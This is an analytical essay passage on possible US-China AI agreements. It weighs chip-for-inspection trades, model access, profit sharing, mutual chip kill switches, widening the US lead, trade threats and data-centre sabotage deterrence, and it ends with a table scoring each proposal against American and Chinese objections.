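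Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place. If they are right, a fixed ratio could work only if it were temporary or came with a promise to shift it later in China's favour, and such a promise would bring back the leader's objection.

The United States has already begun to trade chips, though not in exchange for inspections. In August 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia and AMD, another American chipmaker, to sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) wrote that this turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip". According to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), he allowed sales of better chips in December for a 25% share, while Beijing reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude some of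 the chips from its subsidies. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States got little in return for chips China did not want.

These sales suggest that chips have lost some of their value as an incentive. Beijing is unlikely to open its data centres in exchange for something it is already buying reluctantly. A guaranteed supply over many years, or machines for making chips, might interest it more, but would reduce the United States' lead by more.

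A smaller exchange would limit inspection to chips that the United States sells. Washington may already want something similar from buyers elsewhere. Fudan University expects that the United States may demand to monitor an order of 1,000 chips throughout their working lives, even though the customer must show that it has no links to embargoed countries such as China. It also notes that members of Congress have proposed requiring location checks. The United States could attach the same conditions to chips it sells to Chinese companies. China would reveal relatively little, since the seller already knows how many chips it delivered and to whom. But inspectors would learn nothing about Chinese-made or smuggled chips, so the exchange could not support a national cap.

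The United States would give up less by offering China access to American models than by offering it chips. Scher and colleagues would reward countries for joining an agreement by giving them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Such access would benefit China without moving chips there. Washington would prefer this arrangement because it could withdraw access if China broke the rules, but Beijing would prefer a benefit it could keep, since Washington could also cut off the service during a dispute over Taiwan. American companies would also worry that Chinese users were distilling their models.

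Profit sharing falls somewhere between the two. A tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue would roughly double the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies. A neutral bank could hold the money and release it each time inspectors finished their work. However, China could use the income to expand its chip industry, and Congress would have to accept large payments to a rival.

Vaynman and Volpe would direct the rewards to companies. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI, perhaps through different hardware or verifiable marks. Companies that complied could sell to member governments, and those that refused could lose valuable markets. Inspectors would have less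 reason to look inside ordinary commercial systems. The cartel would not limit anyone's compute, so it avoids the American objection, but a state could still pass off a military project as civilian.

### A switch that stops the other side's chips

Each country could agree to let the other disable its AI chips if it broke the rules. Plan A ends with a version of this idea, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This would give China a means of enforcement that does not depend on how many chips it owns.

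How much power each side gained would depend on the switch's design. If each could switch off 1.8 million H100-equivalents, China could lose every chip inside its borders, while the American companies would lose about an eighth of theirs. If each could switch off all of the other's chips, both could be left with no computing power, but the United States would lose eight times as much. An American government would be giving China the power to stop services that American companies, hospitals and perhaps armed forces relied on. It would be more likely to accept a switch that affected only the clusters used for the largest training runs.

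A switch could also give an advantage to whichever government used it first. Engineers could reduce this danger by giving chips an operating licence that both governments had to renew, perhaps every month. If either government refused, the chips would stop in both countries. China could then halt the American programme only by halting its own, so it would lose more by carrying out the threat.

Neither side would want to trust hardware the other had built. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the tamper-resistant enclosure for the other's chips, since each would try to make it hard for the other to defeat. They doubt this would work for the security processor inside, because a deliberate flaw in the licence system might let one bloc restrict the other's chips in ways the other had not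 agreed to. China already fears hidden backdoors in the H200, so this objection would probably be serious.

The follower would also have to register its chips before anyone could install a switch. Any chips it left out would become more valuable in a shutdown, because a hidden cluster of 50,000 might then be the most powerful one running in either country. Each government would therefore want to inspect the other more thoroughly before accepting a switch, which makes China's objection harder to meet.

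### Widening the lead before talking

McGuire thinks no bargain will work until China has stronger reasons to want one. He sees three ways to change its position:

1. The United States could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope that it then honoured an agreement.
2. It could apply "maximum pressure" by tightening controls until its lead grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.
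3. It could wait for an AI crisis frightening enough to change Chinese priorities.

He rejects the first as a gamble on China's goodwill and the third as a gamble on a disaster. Under the second, he expects American systems to worry China so much that it would welcome even modest limits on them. He also expects China to comply, because better American models would make cheating easier to detect and punish. Until then, he would limit talks to safety and refuse to discuss export controls.

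Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts but says the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. It thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a 12-to-24-month lead. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends.

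The plan meets the leader's objection better than any other, because the United States would give up nothing until it was further ahead. It might also make a later agreement easier to enforce. Under Gan's formula for a rival that does not copy, if the United States has eight times as much compute, an eight-month lead gives it about 12 months to answer a breakout, and an eighteen-month lead gives it about 18 months.

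But McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage. This is a weakness of the plan as well as an attraction, because a state that cannot hurt the leader by leaving an agreement cannot hold the leader to it. Under Gan's payoffs, if China expected 40% of strategic control in a contested race, racing would be worth 0.76 to it, and waiting while the United States advanced would be worth 0.6. China would therefore restart its programme if it caught the United States cheating. If a wider American lead cut China's expected share to 20%, racing would be worth only 0.28, and China would do better to wait. China would then have little reason to trust an American promise, because the United States would have no reason to fear a Chinese response.

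China would also have less to offer. American officials want Chinese companies to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. If the best Chinese models were two years behind, that restraint would matter less to Washington than it does now, because far more capable American models would pose most of the risk. Pressure could therefore make China more willing to sign an agreement but the United States less willing to offer anything in return.

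Another objection is that pressure drives China to build its own chips, which would eventually destroy the American advantage. Some evidence supports this. Huawei's shipments in China rose sharply in the first half of 2026 as Nvidia's fell, and Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips that China is allowed to buy. Anthropic replies that China began its main chip programmes before the export controls, and that there is little evidence they will threaten American leadership. The early start shows that China would have tried anyway, but the controls may still have made it try harder.

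Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, which supports its position for the next few years. Controls may therefore lead Chinese companies to switch to Chinese suppliers long before those suppliers can replace all the lost computing power. American leverage could last into the 2030s, but if the US government used that time only to widen the gap, China might need a deal less by the time talks began.

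China may also prefer to wait. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) describes Beijing as more interested in strengthening its long-term position than in winning breakthroughs with Trump. McGuire's plan would also require several years of consistent American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes a choice for Washington between trading its controls and enforcing them firmly, but considers something in between more likely. A middle course could irritate Beijing without producing the lead McGuire thinks is necessary.

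### Threats to trade and to data centres

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten to throttle trade if China refuses to join it in slowing AI development. Unlike McGuire's proposal, theirs assumes that China will reject permanent inferiority, so the United States would have to pair the threat with terms China could accept. The pressure would fall on the Chinese economy and would not require a larger US lead in AI.

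China can restrict trade too, since it controls much of the world's supply of critical minerals. The National Interest attributes the American decision to sell better chips in 2025 partly to fear of disrupted trade. A threat that hurts both countries is believable only if the United States is willing to bear its share of the damage. Such a threat also doesn't solve the inspection problem, because a government that signs under pressure has a stronger motive to cheat, and its rival has more reason to demand proof.

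The lagging state can also threaten sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state close to dominating AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. The rivals might start by secretly spoiling a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

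Sabotage would give China leverage without requiring it to match American computing power or admit inspectors to its data centres. China would only have to interrupt the most advanced American project. If the United States feared such attacks, it might accept a threshold or advance warnings in exchange for the safety of its sites.

However, the threat is less reliable than a nuclear one, because sabotage may only delay a project. If China disabled a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the American companies would still have more than 99% of their chips and could move the work elsewhere, provided they had saved copies of the model. The United States could retaliate by disabling the same number of chips, which would be more than 5% of those in China.

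In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into three types: defending the sites, threatening to retaliate, and rewarding restraint, for example by sharing technology. Retaliation is difficult if nobody can prove who caused a failure. Defence may include hiding data centres, which would make a treaty harder to verify. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to win could start a war over an ordinary training run.

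In the same volume, James Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring invasion even if one country gains very advanced AI, because that country could not be sure of destroying all of its rival's weapons. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less reason to risk war by attacking American data centres, which makes their threat to do so less believable. If they disagree, the threat is more believable but much more dangerous.

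### Exercises that bear on these bargains

The AI Futures Project says that tabletop exercises, in which participants play out an imagined crisis, helped shape Plan A. The published plan is still a scenario, so its writers chose what both governments would do. Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that nobody had publicly worked through any of the competing plans in nearly as much depth, and called for more scenarios to compare with Plan A. Detailed scenarios can reveal missing steps, but they cannot show that an American or Chinese government would accept the terms.

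*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people make decisions for governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The facilitators found that races were destabilising and that cooperation between states was important for avoiding catastrophe. They observed these patterns over four years and did not run controlled comparisons of different kinds of treaty.

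A more direct test would give one team eight times as many chips as the other and tell only the weaker team how many of its own chips were hidden. Organisers could repeat the negotiation with a cap, a threshold and a warning system, and vary how much inspectors would see. If the stronger team still refused terms that preserved its lead, or the weaker team still refused when inspectors learned only whether it had complied, neither objection would fully explain the result. Former officials from both countries would be better players than students, though they would not face the pressures of office.

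### Scores against both objections

A proposal scores "good" if it would largely remove the objection, "partial" if it would reduce it, and "poor" if it would leave it in place or make it worse. The scores are judgments. No proposal scores "good" on both objections.

| Proposal | American objection to losing the lead | Chinese objection to exposure | Most likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
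| One training threshold | Partial | Poor | Neither government fears catastrophe enough to accept the cost |
| Inspection mostly in the United States | Partial | Partial | A small hidden share of China's chips could break a low threshold |
| Warning of large runs | Good, unless the leader expects a decisive advantage | Partial | The leader refuses when warning would matter most |
| Plan A | Poor | Poor, though China gains American research | The five-year pause outlasts support for it |
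| Matched safety research during a pause | Partial | Partial | It lengthens support for a pause by only about seven months |
| AI cartel | Good | Partial | Military projects hide under civilian labels |
| Chips in return for inspection | Poor | Partial | China wants a dependable supply that the United States will not guarantee |
| Model access or profits in return for inspection | Good for access, partial for profits | Partial | The United States can stop paying |
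| Mutual switch on chips | Poor | Poor | Hidden chips become more valuable, and neither side trusts the hardware |
| Wider American lead before talks | Good | Poor | China cannot hold the United States to its promises |
| Threat to throttle trade | Partial | Poor | China can retaliate |
| Threat of sabotage | Poor | Good | An attack brings only a short delay and could start a war |
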